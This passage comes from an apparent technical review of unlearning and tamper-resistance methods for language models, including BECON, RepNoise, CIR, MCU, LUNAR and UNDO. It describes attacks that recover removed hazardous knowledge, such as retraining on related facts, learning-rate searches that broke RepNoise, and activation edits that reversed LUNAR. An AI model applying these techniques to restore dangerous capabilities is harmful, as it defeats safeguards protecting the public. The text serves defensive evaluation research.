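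A gap in BECON's theory may explain the jump between 10 and 20 epochs. The bound that Nguyen and colleagues prove depends on the size of the gradient at every step of the attack, but training flattens the loss only around the released weights. Once an attack has moved the model out of this flat region, nothing keeps the gradients small. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent on the full dataset, whereas the attacks in the experiment used AdamW. AdamW divides its steps by the recent size of the gradients, so it takes larger steps in a flat region than plain gradient descent would.

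The BECON paper concludes that, on open-weight models, the method "slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it". It suggests that current defences share a limit, citing a 2026 paper by Rosati and others on controlling how fast an attack converges. The harmful share stayed below 6% after all the weights were fine-tuned on 100 harmful samples, but those attacks did not exceed five epochs or a learning rate of 0.00001, which are among the milder settings in the table.

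BECON also had side effects. Accuracy on MMLU barely changed (45.7% to 45.1%), but accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 76.3% to 71.7%. The protected model also learned less from harmless fine-tuning on school mathematics, scoring 16.0% afterwards compared with 18.2% for the unprotected model.

### TAR and RepNoise in later tests

Under the mildest attack in the table, 42.6% of the TAR model's answers were harmful. Deeb and Roger had pointed out that the original TAR paper reported a weakness against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which includes LoRA. Both results suggest that resistance to one way of updating the weights may not carry over to another. The 42.6% figure calls for some caution because Nguyen and colleagues trained the TAR model themselves as a competitor to their own method, and they trained it for refusal, not unlearning.

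That caveat doesn't apply to Deeb and Roger's test of RepNoise. They ran RTT with RepNoise's own dataset on a model supplied by RepNoise's developers. They tried more settings for the learning rate and number of epochs than in their other experiments, and the best run matched the accuracy they got by fine-tuning the original model. An attacker who tried enough settings could therefore still recover the information.

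The table above shows how much the result can depend on that search. RepNoise's harmful share fell slightly, from 13.0% to 9.6%, as the learning rate rose from 0.00001 to 0.00005, but it was 54.5% at 0.0001. An evaluator who stopped at 0.00005 would have seen a strong defence and no sign that doubling the rate would break it.

Xiangyu Qi and others (2025) describe a different problem in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. RepNoise and some later work used a harmful dataset in which the examples for training the defence, attacking it and evaluating it overlapped. A defence trained on the attacker's examples will look stronger than it would against an attacker who uses new ones. Nguyen and colleagues noticed the same overlap and built three separate sets, so it doesn't affect the figures in the table.

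### Sharpness-aware training in a later comparison

Sharpness-aware training has had a harder test on unlearning itself. Xiao and colleagues ran six unlearning methods on Llama 3.1 8B, each with and without SAM, and attacked the results with RTT. Their attack lasted 100 epochs on the WMDP questions and 30 on the Years set, and they recorded the highest accuracy along the way, averaged over neighbouring epochs. Accuracy here means the average probability that the model gave to the right answer. These are the percentages after the attack:

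| Method | Cybersecurity, without → with SAM | Biology, without → with SAM | Years, without → with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 57.1 → 57.7 | 66.7 → 61.9 | 63.4 → 62.9 |
| RMU | 54.6 → 53.5 | 49.8 → 49.0 | 64.3 → 65.6 |
| RMU with CIR | 50.5 → 49.2 | 47.6 → 33.0 | 37.4 → 36.6 |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 37.2 → 28.5 | 29.7 → 31.4 | 39.4 → 36.9 |
| Original model, no unlearning or attack | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |

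MLP breaking is a loss similar to the one used in circuit breakers, and CIR filters each unlearning update to remove the components that many texts share.

SAM made no difference for NPO on cybersecurity, where the attack restored the model's original accuracy with or without it. The largest improvement was for RMU with CIR on biology, where accuracy after the attack fell from 47.6% to 33.0%. The model's MMLU score also fell, from 63.7% to 57.2%, so some of that resistance may simply reflect greater damage to the model. SAM also produced the best cybersecurity result in the comparison, 28.5%, which is lower than the 31.6% from Xiao and colleagues' own method.

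They conclude that SAM's benefits are inconsistent, and their full results support this. They print identical figures for MLP breaking with SAM on cybersecurity and on the Years set, so at least one entry is probably a copying error. SAM lowered accuracy after the attack in twelve of the other sixteen comparisons, but by more than five points in only four. The test sets, a held-out fifth of the questions, contained only about 29 questions in biology and 41 in cybersecurity, so differences of a few points are weak evidence in either direction.

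The protected radius offers one explanation for the weak results. SAM prepares a model for weight changes of length up to ρ. An attacker who takes T gradient steps at learning rate η can move the weights by as much as

$$\eta \sum_{i=1}^{T} \lVert g_i \rVert$$

where g_i is the gradient at step i. While this sum is smaller than ρ, the attack stays inside the region that training covered. A run of 100 epochs has many more chances to leave it than a run of a few dozen updates. For the same reason, these figures don't place SAM below BECON. Nguyen and colleagues tested NPO with BECON on a much smaller attack, and nobody can tell from their result how it would do after 100 epochs of RTT.

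### Why the protection may cover only one class of attack

The objective rewards making the simulated attack fail, and the loss falls just as far whether the knowledge is removed or remains where that particular attack can't reach it. BECON's two terms, for example, change the slope and curvature that a gradient-based attacker encounters. Neither term is designed to erase facts, and the method relies on NPO for the forgetting. Training may still remove some knowledge, but the objective doesn't require it.

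An attack of a kind not simulated in training may still recover the knowledge. For instance, a plateau in the weights does not block the activation edits that restored the knowledge in Łucki and colleagues' RMU model. Latent adversarial training has the opposite weakness. A shift in the hidden state at one layer can imitate the effect of changes to earlier layers, provided the effect stays within ε. But it cannot represent the changes that fine-tuning also makes to later layers.

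Vaccine, a defence for safety training, gives some indirect evidence on this. It is related to latent adversarial training and trains models to withstand disturbances in their embeddings, the internal vectors that represent the input. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the harmful share with Vaccine was 1.6% after five epochs of fine-tuning. After 100 epochs it was 59.4%, higher than for TAR, RepNoise, Booster or BECON. Training against disturbed internal values therefore gave some protection against short fine-tuning runs, but it did not last.

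Deeb and Roger warn that methods built to slow fine-tuning can mislead evaluators who measure unlearning by how long a model takes to relearn. A long relearning time may mean that the model has lost the knowledge, or that the defence has made each training step less productive.

### What a result within a budget establishes

If a defence holds within a stated budget, an attacker with that data, learning rate and number of steps will recover no more than the test found. This result is most useful when somebody can enforce the budget. For example, a company that offers fine-tuning as a service chooses the learning rate and the number of epochs, and customers supply only the data. Nguyen and colleagues simulated such a service with 1,000 customer samples, a fifth of them harmful, and 20 epochs of training. BECON cut the share of harmful answers from 23.9% to 3.7%. The provider can count on a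 similar figure as long as the customers' harmful data resemble the data used to train the defence.

With open weights, the attacker decides how much to train the model, and can easily train for longer or raise the learning rate. Shankar and colleagues argue that the right method and the right test both depend on which attackers a developer has to stop. They think hazardous knowledge calls for true forgetting, because some of the people who want it may have full access to the model. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may only require making knowledge hard enough to reach, but they point out that developers have tended to overestimate how hard they have made it.

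Resistance to an attack with a small budget is little evidence that the knowledge is gone, because it is equally consistent with removal and with slow relearning. RTT could help distinguish the two in BECON's case, since an evaluator could run it for hundreds of epochs at many learning rates without revealing the answers to the model.

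## Methods that change only the representations specific to the target facts

Two recent methods, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) and Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), have kept accuracy on pretrained facts fairly close to chance under Deeb and Roger's attack, retraining on T (RTT). Neither method simulates an attacker. Both are based on an explanation of why fine-tuning undoes unlearning so easily. Ordinary unlearning damages features that the target facts share with many other texts, and training on almost any related data repairs those features. Both methods therefore try to change only what is specific to the target facts. Their results are the best evidence from RTT that unlearning can do more than hide pretrained knowledge.

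### Why unlearning one fact damages others

A model can become less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" by losing the link between France and Paris, but also by losing the meaning of "capital" or the tendency to give an answer after "is". Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, use this example to explain why unlearning fails. They compared the weight updates that would unlearn different facts in a small model, Llama 3.2 1B. The updates for Paris and for "The capital of Spain is Madrid" pointed in nearly the same direction, so by their measure, unlearning the first fact unlearns the second 84% as strongly. The overlap with more distant facts, such as that diamond contains carbon, was about 8%.

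The overlap depended more on wording than on meaning. When Sondej and Yang stated the fact about France in German, the overlap with the English version was 54%, and in Russian it was only 16%. Unlearning the English sentence would therefore affect the model's knowledge of Spain's capital more than its knowledge of the same fact about France in Russian. They conclude that developers would have to unlearn a fact in other languages too.

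These percentages compare the directions of single updates, so they predict the effect of a small step and don't measure how many answers a model loses over a full run. But they suggest how RTT can bring back facts that the attacker never sees. Suppose a developer unlearns several hundred facts about viruses, and the scores fall mainly because the model has lost some general concepts of biology. The facts in T involve the same concepts, so fine-tuning on T repairs those concepts and the answers in V come back too, even though they can't be inferred from T. If this is right, forgetting that leaves general abilities intact should survive an attack, and Sondej and Yang found this pattern in 50 unlearning runs.

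### How CIR filters the update

CIR works on the MLP modules, the parts of each layer that, according to earlier research, hold most of a model's factual knowledge. For each token of text, training forms the update to a weight matrix in such a module from two vectors. One is the activation a that enters the module. The other is the gradient g, which gives the change in the loss for a small change in the module's output. With learning rate η, the update is

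$$\Delta W = -\eta\, g\, a^{\top}$$

If another text sends the activation b into the same module, the update changes the module's output on that text by

$$\Delta W\, b = -\eta\,(a \cdot b)\, g$$

So the side effect on the other text depends on how much the two activations overlap. The overlap is large for the two sentences about capitals because most of what an activation encodes is general. Removing the general part of a makes a · b small for unrelated texts, so the update barely affects them.

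Nobody has a list of the general features, so Sondej and Yang use frequency as a stand-in: a feature that appears across many texts is probably not specific to one fact. They find the common directions with principal component analysis (PCA), which takes a collection of vectors and finds the directions along which they vary most. Let m be the mean activation, scaled to length one, and let p₁ to p_k be the k leading principal components. CIR removes the mean direction first and then the components:

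$$a' = a - (a \cdot m)\,m, \qquad a_{\text{pure}} = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (a' \cdot p_i)\,p_i$$

It does the same to the gradients, with their own mean and components, and forms the update from the two purified vectors. The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. In the first epoch, the developer runs the forget set through the model and stores the activations and gradients of each MLP module, without changing any weights.
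2. PCA finds the common directions for each module.
3. In the next epoch, CIR removes these directions from every new activation and gradient, and updates the weights with what is left. The developer can add some training on the retain set.
4. The common directions drift as the weights change, so the developer recomputes them after every epoch.
5. Unlearning stops when the model's loss on Wikipedia text has risen by 0.1%.

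Sondej and Yang removed 24 components from the activations and 36 from the gradients, and any number between 12 and 48 worked about equally well. They had first tried setting some entries of the vectors to zero, which worked better than blocking changes to individual weights but was still too coarse, because a model can use one entry to encode several features. Their method, CIR, takes less than three seconds of processor time per fact.

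The filter needs an unlearning loss to go with it. Losses on the model's final output were not enough. The best of them stopped the model from producing the answer, but the model could still recognize it in a multiple-choice question. Sondej and Yang therefore adapted the loss from circuit breakers. If z is the output of an MLP module on forget-set text, their MLP-breaking loss is

$$L_{\text{MLP}} = \frac{\text{ReLU}(z_{\text{new}} \cdot z_{\text{orig}})}{\text{mean}\,\lVert z_{\text{orig}} \rVert^2}$$

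The new loss differs from circuit breakers in two ways. First, it uses a dot product, whereas circuit breakers lower the cosine between the old and new vectors. Training can lower the cosine by adding a large vector in a random direction, which leaves the original signal in place. Adding such a vector doesn't lower the dot product, so training has to shrink the original signal itself. Second, the new loss acts on each module's output before it joins the hidden state, which accumulates the contributions of all the earlier layers.

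A comparison from their search for settings separates the effect of the filter from the effect of the loss. All three versions stopped at 0.5% disruption, and none trained on the retain set. After the attack, accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions was 57.2% with circuit breakers alone, about where the original model starts. Adding the CIR filter lowered it to 43.7%, and then replacing the loss with MLP breaking while keeping the filter lowered it to 37.4%, so the filter accounts for about two thirds of the drop in accuracy.

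This is more informative than the paper's headline, which is that CIR lowered accuracy after the attack 80 times as much as circuit breakers on biology and 30 times as much on cybersecurity. The NeurIPS abstract of *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* gives 30 and 6 times instead. Circuit breakers lowered accuracy by so little that a small change in their result moves the ratio enormously. (The baselines also had a looser limit on disruption than CIR.)

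### What an attack restores first

Xiao and colleagues, who developed MCU, looked at how unlearning and a later attack move a model's internal representations. They applied PCA to the MLP outputs of Llama 3.1 8B on forget-set text. A few dominant components held most of the variance, and thousands of minor components shared the rest. Let h_orig, h_un and h_att be the representation of a text before unlearning, after unlearning and after the attack. For the component with direction v_k, they define

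$$\text{Recovery ratio}_k = \frac{(h_{\text{un}} - h_{\text{att}}) \cdot v_k}{(h_{\text{un}} - h_{\text{orig}}) \cdot v_k}$$

A value of 1 means that the attack fully reversed the change along that direction, and 0 means that it reversed none of it. (This is not Deeb and Roger's recovery rate, which compares accuracies.)

Unlearning moved the representations mostly along the dominant components, and the attack often reversed more than 90% of that movement. The minor components changed little, but the attack reversed less of that change. Xiao and colleagues saw the same pattern with gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and MLP breaking, and when they used LoRA.

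They derive the pattern from a simplified model of training. If σ_k² is the variance along component k, T the number of attack steps and c a positive constant, then

$$\text{Recovery ratio}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

Each step of the attack closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap along each component, and that fraction grows with that component's variance. According to the formula, an attack just long enough to reverse 90% of the change along a dominant component would reverse only about 2% along a component with a hundredth of the variance. A developer who wants the change to last should therefore make it along low-variance components.

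The derivation assumes that representations change in proportion to changes in the weights, which holds exactly only for infinitely wide networks. Xiao and colleagues argue that this is a fair approximation while the changes are small, which is more plausible for careful unlearning than for an attack of 100 epochs. The derivation also assumes that a training step on one text moves the representations of all other texts by about the same amount. Sondej and Yang's example suggests otherwise, since the overlap between facts ranged from 84% for the Spanish capital to 8% for the composition of diamond. The formula is best read as a rough account of which changes go first.

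Taken by itself, the formula also implies delay and not removal. An attacker who trains for a hundred times as many steps would reverse 90% of the change along the minor component too. Xiao and colleagues offer a further argument for why even a very long attack should fail. Let ρ be the share of the variance along a component that texts on the same topic have in common, and B the number of texts in a training batch. The ratio of useful signal to noise in the attacker's gradient is then roughly

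$$\sqrt{\frac{B\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

For dominant components, ρ is close to 1 and the texts in a batch all push the same way. For minor components, Xiao and colleagues take ρ to be close to zero, because these directions encode details of individual texts. The pushes then cancel out, and no amount of training on other facts can rebuild the lost values. This would be removal in Deeb and Roger's sense, at least against an attacker who has only T. But the conclusion holds only if ρ is almost exactly zero. If ρ were 1%, a batch of 100 texts would already carry as much signal as noise.

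### How MCU changes the loss

MCU removes the dominant directions from the representations before it computes the loss. Let v₀ be the mean direction and v₁ to v_{K−1} the leading principal components of the original model on the forget set. The minor part of a representation h is

$$M(h) = h - \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} (h \cdot v_k)\, v_k$$

Added to MLP breaking, it gives the loss

$$L_{\text{MCU}} = \text{ReLU}\left(\frac{M(h_{\text{new}}) \cdot M(h_{\text{orig}})}{\lVert M(h_{\text{orig}}) \rVert^2}\right)$$

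A change along a dominant direction no longer lowers this loss, so training has to erase the original signal in the minor directions. For their main results, Xiao and colleagues removed 32 of 4,096 directions for cybersecurity and for the Years set, and 8 for biology. They also built an MCU version of RMU that pushes only the minor part towards the random target.

CIR and MCU remove similar directions at different points. MCU changes the loss, while CIR leaves the loss alone and filters the resulting update, so a developer can combine them.

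### Results under retraining on T

Xiao and colleagues ran RTT on all the combinations. The table below shows accuracy on V after the attack, in percent. The last column shows the cybersecurity models' MMLU score before the attack.

| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Years | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no unlearning or attack | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 | 65.1 |
| RMU | 54.6 | 49.8 | 64.3 | 52.8 |
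| MLP breaking | 55.8 | 58.8 | 51.5 | 61.8 |
| MLP breaking with MCU | 52.0 | 57.5 | 49.5 | 60.4 |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 37.2 | 29.7 | 39.4 | 65.0 |
| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 31.6 | 26.4 | 30.9 | 64.7 |

The attack restored almost all of the RMU model's accuracy on cybersecurity and on the Years set, much as Deeb and Roger had found. With CIR and MCU together, accuracy stayed between one and seven points above chance on all three sets, and the cybersecurity model's MMLU score fell by less than half a point. Heavy damage can also make a model hard to retrain, but a model that has kept its general abilities should be able to relearn whatever the attack makes accessible, so the low scores are much harder to explain as a side effect of general damage.

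Most of the robustness comes from CIR, which lowers accuracy after the attack by 19 points on cybersecurity and 29 on biology. MCU without CIR lowers it by only four points and one point, respectively. Xiao and colleagues' theory does not easily explain this difference, because MCU's loss targets the minor directions with or without CIR. They concede that the loss constrains only the signal at the module's output, and that the resulting weight update can still disturb other directions. CIR may be needed to keep that disturbance small.

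They also found that even with CIR, the representations still move mostly along the dominant components, yet CIR resists the attack far better than MLP breaking alone. They explain this by curvature in weight space. Under some further assumptions, CIR's filter leaves only weight changes to which the attacker's loss is not very sensitive, so gradient descent reverses them slowly. This explanation is plausible, but it again predicts slow recovery, and it means that variance in the representations can't fully explain CIR's resistance.

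MCU helps less than CIR, but fairly consistently. Accuracy after the attack was lower with MCU in all twelve of Xiao and colleagues' comparisons, which cover two losses and three datasets, each with and without CIR. Adding MCU to CIR lowered cybersecurity accuracy after the attack from 30.3% to 24.3% on Gemma 2 9B and from 41.7% to 36.4% on Qwen3 8B.

Some of these comparisons mix the resistance to attack with the amount of forgetting beforehand. On cybersecurity, for instance, the CIR model scored 20.2% before the attack and the model with MCU 25.9%. Xiao and colleagues therefore saved both models after every epoch, attacked every saved version, and compared versions that had started from nearly the same score:

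| Set and method | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, CIR | 23.6% | 38.9% |
| Cybersecurity, CIR and MCU | 23.9% | 32.6% |
| Biology, CIR | 23.2% | 29.6% |
| Biology, CIR and MCU | 22.8% | 25.4% |

MCU keeps its advantage here, and the models' losses on Wikipedia text were almost identical. To reach this point, the MCU model needed about twice as many unlearning steps on cybersecurity and 1.5 times as many on biology.

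The CIR model scores 20.2%. Accuracy is again the average probability of the right answer, so a model with no knowledge of the facts should score about 25%. A score clearly below that can mean that the model avoids the right answers, which it could do only if it retained some trace of them. The gap here is small enough to be noise, but it is still a reason to prefer a method that scores at chance over one that scores below it.

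Xiao and colleagues tested whether the choice of directions matters by removing the same number of other directions from MCU's loss. On cybersecurity, removing the dominant directions gave 31.6% after the attack. Removing the next 32 components gave 36.9%, and removing 32 random directions gave 37.6%, which is no better than leaving MCU out. The order was the same on biology, at 26.4%, 29.3% and 29.7%. So the benefit comes from avoiding the dominant directions, not from shrinking the space in which the loss operates.

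### An attack on the activations

An attack designed with MCU in mind might do better than RTT. Xiao and colleagues tried one in which the attacker also has the original model, and fine-tunes the unlearned model until its MLP activations on T match the original ones. They then measured accuracy on V:

| Method | Cybersecurity, before → after | Biology, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 25.2% → 58.6% | 35.1% → 64.7% |
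| MLP breaking with CIR | 19.1% → 35.8% | 20.5% → 31.8% |
| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.8% → 28.7% | 23.9% → 28.0% |

This is a diagnostic test rather than a realistic threat, because anyone who had the original model would not need to attack the unlearned one. The test is useful because the attacker can see from the original activations exactly what unlearning changed on T. The gradient ascent model returned to its original accuracy on both sets, while the model with CIR and MCU gained three or four points. If the facts in V had merely been hidden by a general distortion that also affected T, undoing the distortion on T should have made them recoverable.

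Xiao and colleagues call this a strictly stronger threat than RTT. The attacker has more information, but the attack was not consistently more effective. On cybersecurity, accuracy after the attack was lower than after RTT for both the CIR model (35.8% against 37.2%) and the model with MCU (28.7% against 31.6%). On biology, it was slightly higher than after RTT for both. An evaluator should therefore use the higher of the two results for each model, which on cybersecurity is the ordinary RTT result.

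### How far the results can be trusted

The question sets are small. Sondej and Yang started with Deeb and Roger's deduplicated version of WMDP and kept only questions that had short answers and that Llama 3.1 8B answered better than chance. That left 144 questions on biology and 203 on cybersecurity, and RTT uses only a fifth of them for testing. If the probability of the right answer varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over the roughly 41 cybersecurity questions in V has a standard error of nearly five points. The 23-point gap between RMU and the combined method on cybersecurity is far larger than that, but the 3.3-point gap between CIR and CIR with MCU on biology is smaller. Testing both methods on the same questions does make that comparison more precise than two separate samples would.

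Single MCU results can change a lot with the method's settings. On biology, the number of removed directions, K, made a large difference when it was small. Removing two directions gave 36.7% after the attack, worse than CIR alone, while removing four gave 24.3%. Leaving the mean direction out of the removed set gave 35.4% instead of 26.4%. These differences are larger than the improvement Xiao and colleagues report for MCU on this set.

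They also chose K partly by looking for low accuracy after the attack, which is the result they report. Choosing this way usually makes results look better than they are. It probably matters little here, because accuracy stayed between 31.3% and 33.3% on cybersecurity for every value from 2 to 32, and between 24.2% and 26.4% on biology for every value from 4 to 32. The chosen values weren't the best in either range.

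Accuracy here is the average probability that the model gives to the right option, whereas WMDP's usual scoring counts how often that option is the most probable. A model that gave the right option 40% and each of the other three 20% on every question would score 40% here and 100% under the usual scoring. The average picks up partial knowledge that the usual scoring ignores, but an attacker cares about the usual scoring, because they only have to read off the most probable answer. Readers can't tell from an average of 31.6% how often the right option came first.

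Some of the accuracy that remains above chance may not come from recovered knowledge. Sondej and Yang found cybersecurity questions that a person could answer by reading them closely. One asks what the "max_len" flag of a software testing tool does, and the right answer is that it sets the maximum length of a test input. The right answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 questions on which the attack raised accuracy, but in only one of the other seven (14%). That comparison is weak because seven questions are so few, but the "max_len" example is convincing. Some questions would be answerable even after complete removal, which would make CIR's results slightly better than they look.

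The forget sets raise a more serious problem for using these methods in practice. For each test question, Sondej and Yang had GPT-4.1 write short sentences stating the answer, and used three of them for unlearning. Xiao and colleagues used the same material. Both groups therefore tested their models on the same facts they had trained them to forget. No such list exists for real hazardous knowledge, so developers need the forgetting to extend to facts that nobody wrote down. A method designed to affect only the listed facts may be worse at this than a less selective one. Sondej and Yang acknowledge that covering biology and cybersecurity properly would mean unlearning orders of magnitude more facts, and that the existing WMDP documents are mostly harmless text. Experts would have to write better documents, and publishing them would be dangerous.

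Neither result covers the full range of attacks. Xiao and colleagues did not test MCU against jailbreaks or quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision and can bring back unlearned knowledge by accident. They also don't describe a search over learning rates like Deeb and Roger's, although the attacks on BECON showed how much the learning rate can matter.

Xiao and colleagues, the only outsiders to have tested CIR, used it as a baseline for their own method and still found it far more resistant than RMU. They used the same model, filtered questions and attack as the original test, so they confirmed the result only in that setting. No outside group appears to have replicated MCU's results yet. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) have since developed a successor to CIR, *RepSelect*, which removes the leading principal components from the weight gradients directly. They tested it on four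 families of models and report that the reduction in accuracy after relearning was 4 to 50 times as large as with the best of five older methods. These ratios have the same weakness as the earlier ones. They also report near-perfect resistance to prompts that contain a few worked examples. Two of the three researchers also developed CIR, so this work is not an independent replication.

### Other ways of changing representations

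A method from August 2025 puts the projection into the model itself. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, add matrices after some of the MLP layers that delete a few directions from whatever passes through:

$$P = I - Q^{\top} Q$$

The rows of Q are the directions to delete. Wu and colleagues start from the directions that are prominent in forget-set text after removing everything that retain-set text uses, then train Q to lower performance on the forget set. Once P has deleted a direction from a hidden state, what was there can't be recovered from the result. Wu and colleagues unlearned questions about genes and traits from Llama 2 7B, then fine-tuned the model on neighbouring topics in biology. After five epochs of fine-tuning, accuracy was 38.3%, compared with 50.6% for the best other method and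 about 35% for guessing.

However, the deletion is irreversible only for the hidden state. Wu and colleagues train only Q, so all the original weights are still there. An attacker who has the model could remove the added matrices and recover the original model. Their method may suit a company that keeps its weights private, but it does not remove knowledge from the weights.

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, look for hiding in individual neurons, by which they mean single entries of the internal vectors. They measure a neuron's influence on an answer by multiplying its activation h by the effect of a small change in h on the probability p of the answer:

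$$A = h \cdot \frac{\partial p}{\partial h}$$

A neuron has a positive influence if it supports the answer and a negative influence if it works against it. If unlearning erased a fact, the positive influences should shrink. In an instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, Yang and colleagues found that with most common methods the negative influences grew by more than the positive ones shrank. They call the neurons responsible "spurious unlearning neurons" and argue that the knowledge comes back when further training disturbs these neurons.

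SSIUU adds a penalty to gradient difference that keeps negative influences from growing. Its developers unlearned facts about celebrities, retrained the model on a tenth of them, and tested it on the rest, using only questions it had got wrong after unlearning. The gradient difference model answered 48.1% of these correctly, compared with 14.8% for the SSIUU model and 18.3% for NPO, which has no such penalty. On invented authors, where the score measures how closely an answer matches the right one, retraining raised the SSIUU model's score from 17.8 to 31.8 and the gradient difference model's from 19.3 to 45.4. SSIUU therefore reduced recovery but did not prevent it. The finding that SSIUU produces fewer spurious neurons is partly true by construction, since its loss penalizes them, but the results after retraining are separate evidence that suppression was part of the problem.

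Changing a model's representations doesn't guarantee that the knowledge is gone, though, as LUNAR shows. LUNAR retrains one matrix in one layer so that activations on forget-set text move to a region where the model says that it doesn't know. It had looked robust in its developers' tests, which included some attacks on the model's internals. A later red-teaming exercise tested it on Llama 2 7B with facts from invented legal contracts. Reinforcement learning that rewarded answers close to the right ones raised accuracy on the unlearned facts from about 5% to 60% in five epochs. The reward depended on the right answers, so the training may have taught the model some of them. A second attack avoided that problem by editing the activations. It compared the activations on questions that the model refused with those on questions that it answered, which helped identify the altered layer and the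 direction of the shift. Reversing the shift brought accuracy to 45%, without any access to the original weights. The attacker needed to find only one direction because LUNAR had moved the activations almost entirely along it.

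## Distillation and filtered pretraining as examples of removal

All the methods so far adjust the weights of a trained model, so some of the targeted knowledge may survive. Developers can avoid this problem by training a new model that never acquires the knowledge, either by having it imitate an unlearned model or by removing the hazardous text from the pretraining data. Researchers have found that models made in these ways relearn the missing material much more slowly than ordinary unlearned models. This is strong evidence that removal is possible, but both approaches require far more compute than fine-tuning, and many people would not call either of them unlearning.

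### Matching the outputs of a never-trained model

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English and a billion of Korean, and treated Korean as the knowledge to remove. As the ideal target for unlearning, they trained a second model of the same design on the English alone, which they call the oracle. They also ran an arithmetic version with models of 300 million weights, in which the full model learned all four operations and the oracle saw only addition and subtraction.

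They then used distillation, which trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. At each position in a text, the loss compares the probabilities that the two models give to every possible next token w:

$$L = \sum_{w} p_{\text{teacher}}(w)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(w)}{p_{\text{student}}(w)}$$

The teacher was the reference model, which was never trained on Korean. One student started from the weights of a model trained on Korean, and another started from random weights. The loss is zero when a student's outputs match the teacher's exactly. Both students reached a loss close to zero, so both behaved almost exactly like the teacher.

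Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned both students and the reference on about eight million tokens of Korean over 500 steps. They tried ten learning rates and recorded the best result for the attacker at each point in the run. The student that started from trained weights regained Korean quickly, while the one that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the reference. The arithmetic models showed the same pattern. Both students had the same teacher and training data, so the difference must come from what remained of the original weights.

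The experiment shows that a model can match a never-trained reference on ordinary outputs and still hold hidden knowledge. This happens because the loss depends only on outputs. Once they match, the loss no longer pushes the weights to change, so knowledge that no longer affects those outputs can stay in the weights.

*Divergence Decoding* (2026) uses two auxiliary models to steer a model's outputs away from the forget set at inference time. To avoid running three models, a developer can distil the steered outputs into a single model. The student is the original model, however, so the result from Lee and colleagues suggests that fine-tuning could bring the knowledge back.

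### Distilling an unlearned model into new weights

A developer who already had a never-trained reference would not need to unlearn anything. Lee and colleagues therefore tested whether an unlearned model could serve as the teacher:

1. They unlearned Korean, or multiplication and division, from the full model.
2. They created a student with the same architecture and random weights.
3. They trained the student to match the unlearned model's outputs on the original pretraining text, for as many steps as the original pretraining had taken.

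The teachers came from three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU and maximum entropy. Maximum entropy trains the model to give every token equal probability on forget-set text. Unlearning required labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data.

The maximum entropy teacher illustrates why hidden knowledge doesn't reach the student. Unlearning raised its prediction loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, while its loss on English hardly changed (4.94 to 4.99). These models use the Google Gemma 2 vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and a model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of about 12.45. The teacher's weights may still contain a good deal of Korean, but its outputs contain almost none of it. Distillation includes Korean text, but it trains the student to match the teacher's nearly uniform predictions on that text, not to predict the next Korean word.

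The distilled models relearned much more slowly than their teachers with all three methods, in both language and arithmetic. In some cases, their relearning curves came close to that of the never-trained reference. The weakest result was for RMU in arithmetic, where the teacher was also poor. After unlearning, the RMU teacher still got 6.8% of multiplication and division problems right, and its accuracy on addition and subtraction had fallen from 87.5% to 62%. The maximum entropy teacher scored 1.3% and 80%, respectively. Distillation passes on whatever the teacher's outputs still contain, along with any damage to the abilities the teacher was supposed to keep.

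That dependence on the teacher could be a bigger problem for hazardous knowledge. Korean is easy to tell apart from English, and Lee and colleagues could check whether the teacher still predicted it. Dangerous virology overlaps with ordinary biology, so gaps in the unlearning are harder to spot. If unlearning misses part of the topic, the teacher will still predict that part well, and the student will learn it from the teacher's outputs.

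### Damaging the weights instead of replacing them

Training a student from random weights costs about as much as pretraining. Lee and colleagues therefore propose a cheaper version, Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), which starts the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

N is random noise of the size normally used for a new model's starting weights, β scales it, and α sets how much to damage the weights. When α is zero, the student starts as an exact copy of the unlearned model. When α and β are both one, it starts from random weights. The student is then trained by distillation until it reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on the material it should retain, or until it has gone through the pretraining data once.

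Lee and colleagues measure robustness on a scale set by two other models. If P is performance on the forgotten material after an attack,

$$\text{Robustness} = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{never trained}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

A score of 0 means that UNDO added nothing to ordinary unlearning, and 1 means that the model relearned no more than the reference did. With β fixed at 0.1, raising α increased both robustness and the computation needed for repair. Damage of α = 0.2 was enough to make a noticeable difference on Korean, but arithmetic required at least 0.55. At the strongest settings, UNDO matched the robustness of the reference, which was never trained on the data to be forgotten, with 60–80% of the computation needed to train that reference.

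At α = 0.6, the repair took about 35% of the pretraining data for language and 20% for arithmetic. Lee and colleagues compared UNDO at this setting with sharpness-aware training and RepNoise, which lost much of their effect as the attack grew to 500 steps. UNDO stayed effective at every attack strength they tried.

UNDO's robustness is harder to explain than the robustness of a student that starts with random weights. At α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the student starts with 40% of each unlearned weight plus noise at 6% of its usual size. Most of the information in the unlearned model is probably still there when distillation begins. If the knowledge is gone at the end, distillation must have overwritten it, and only the relearning curves support that conclusion.

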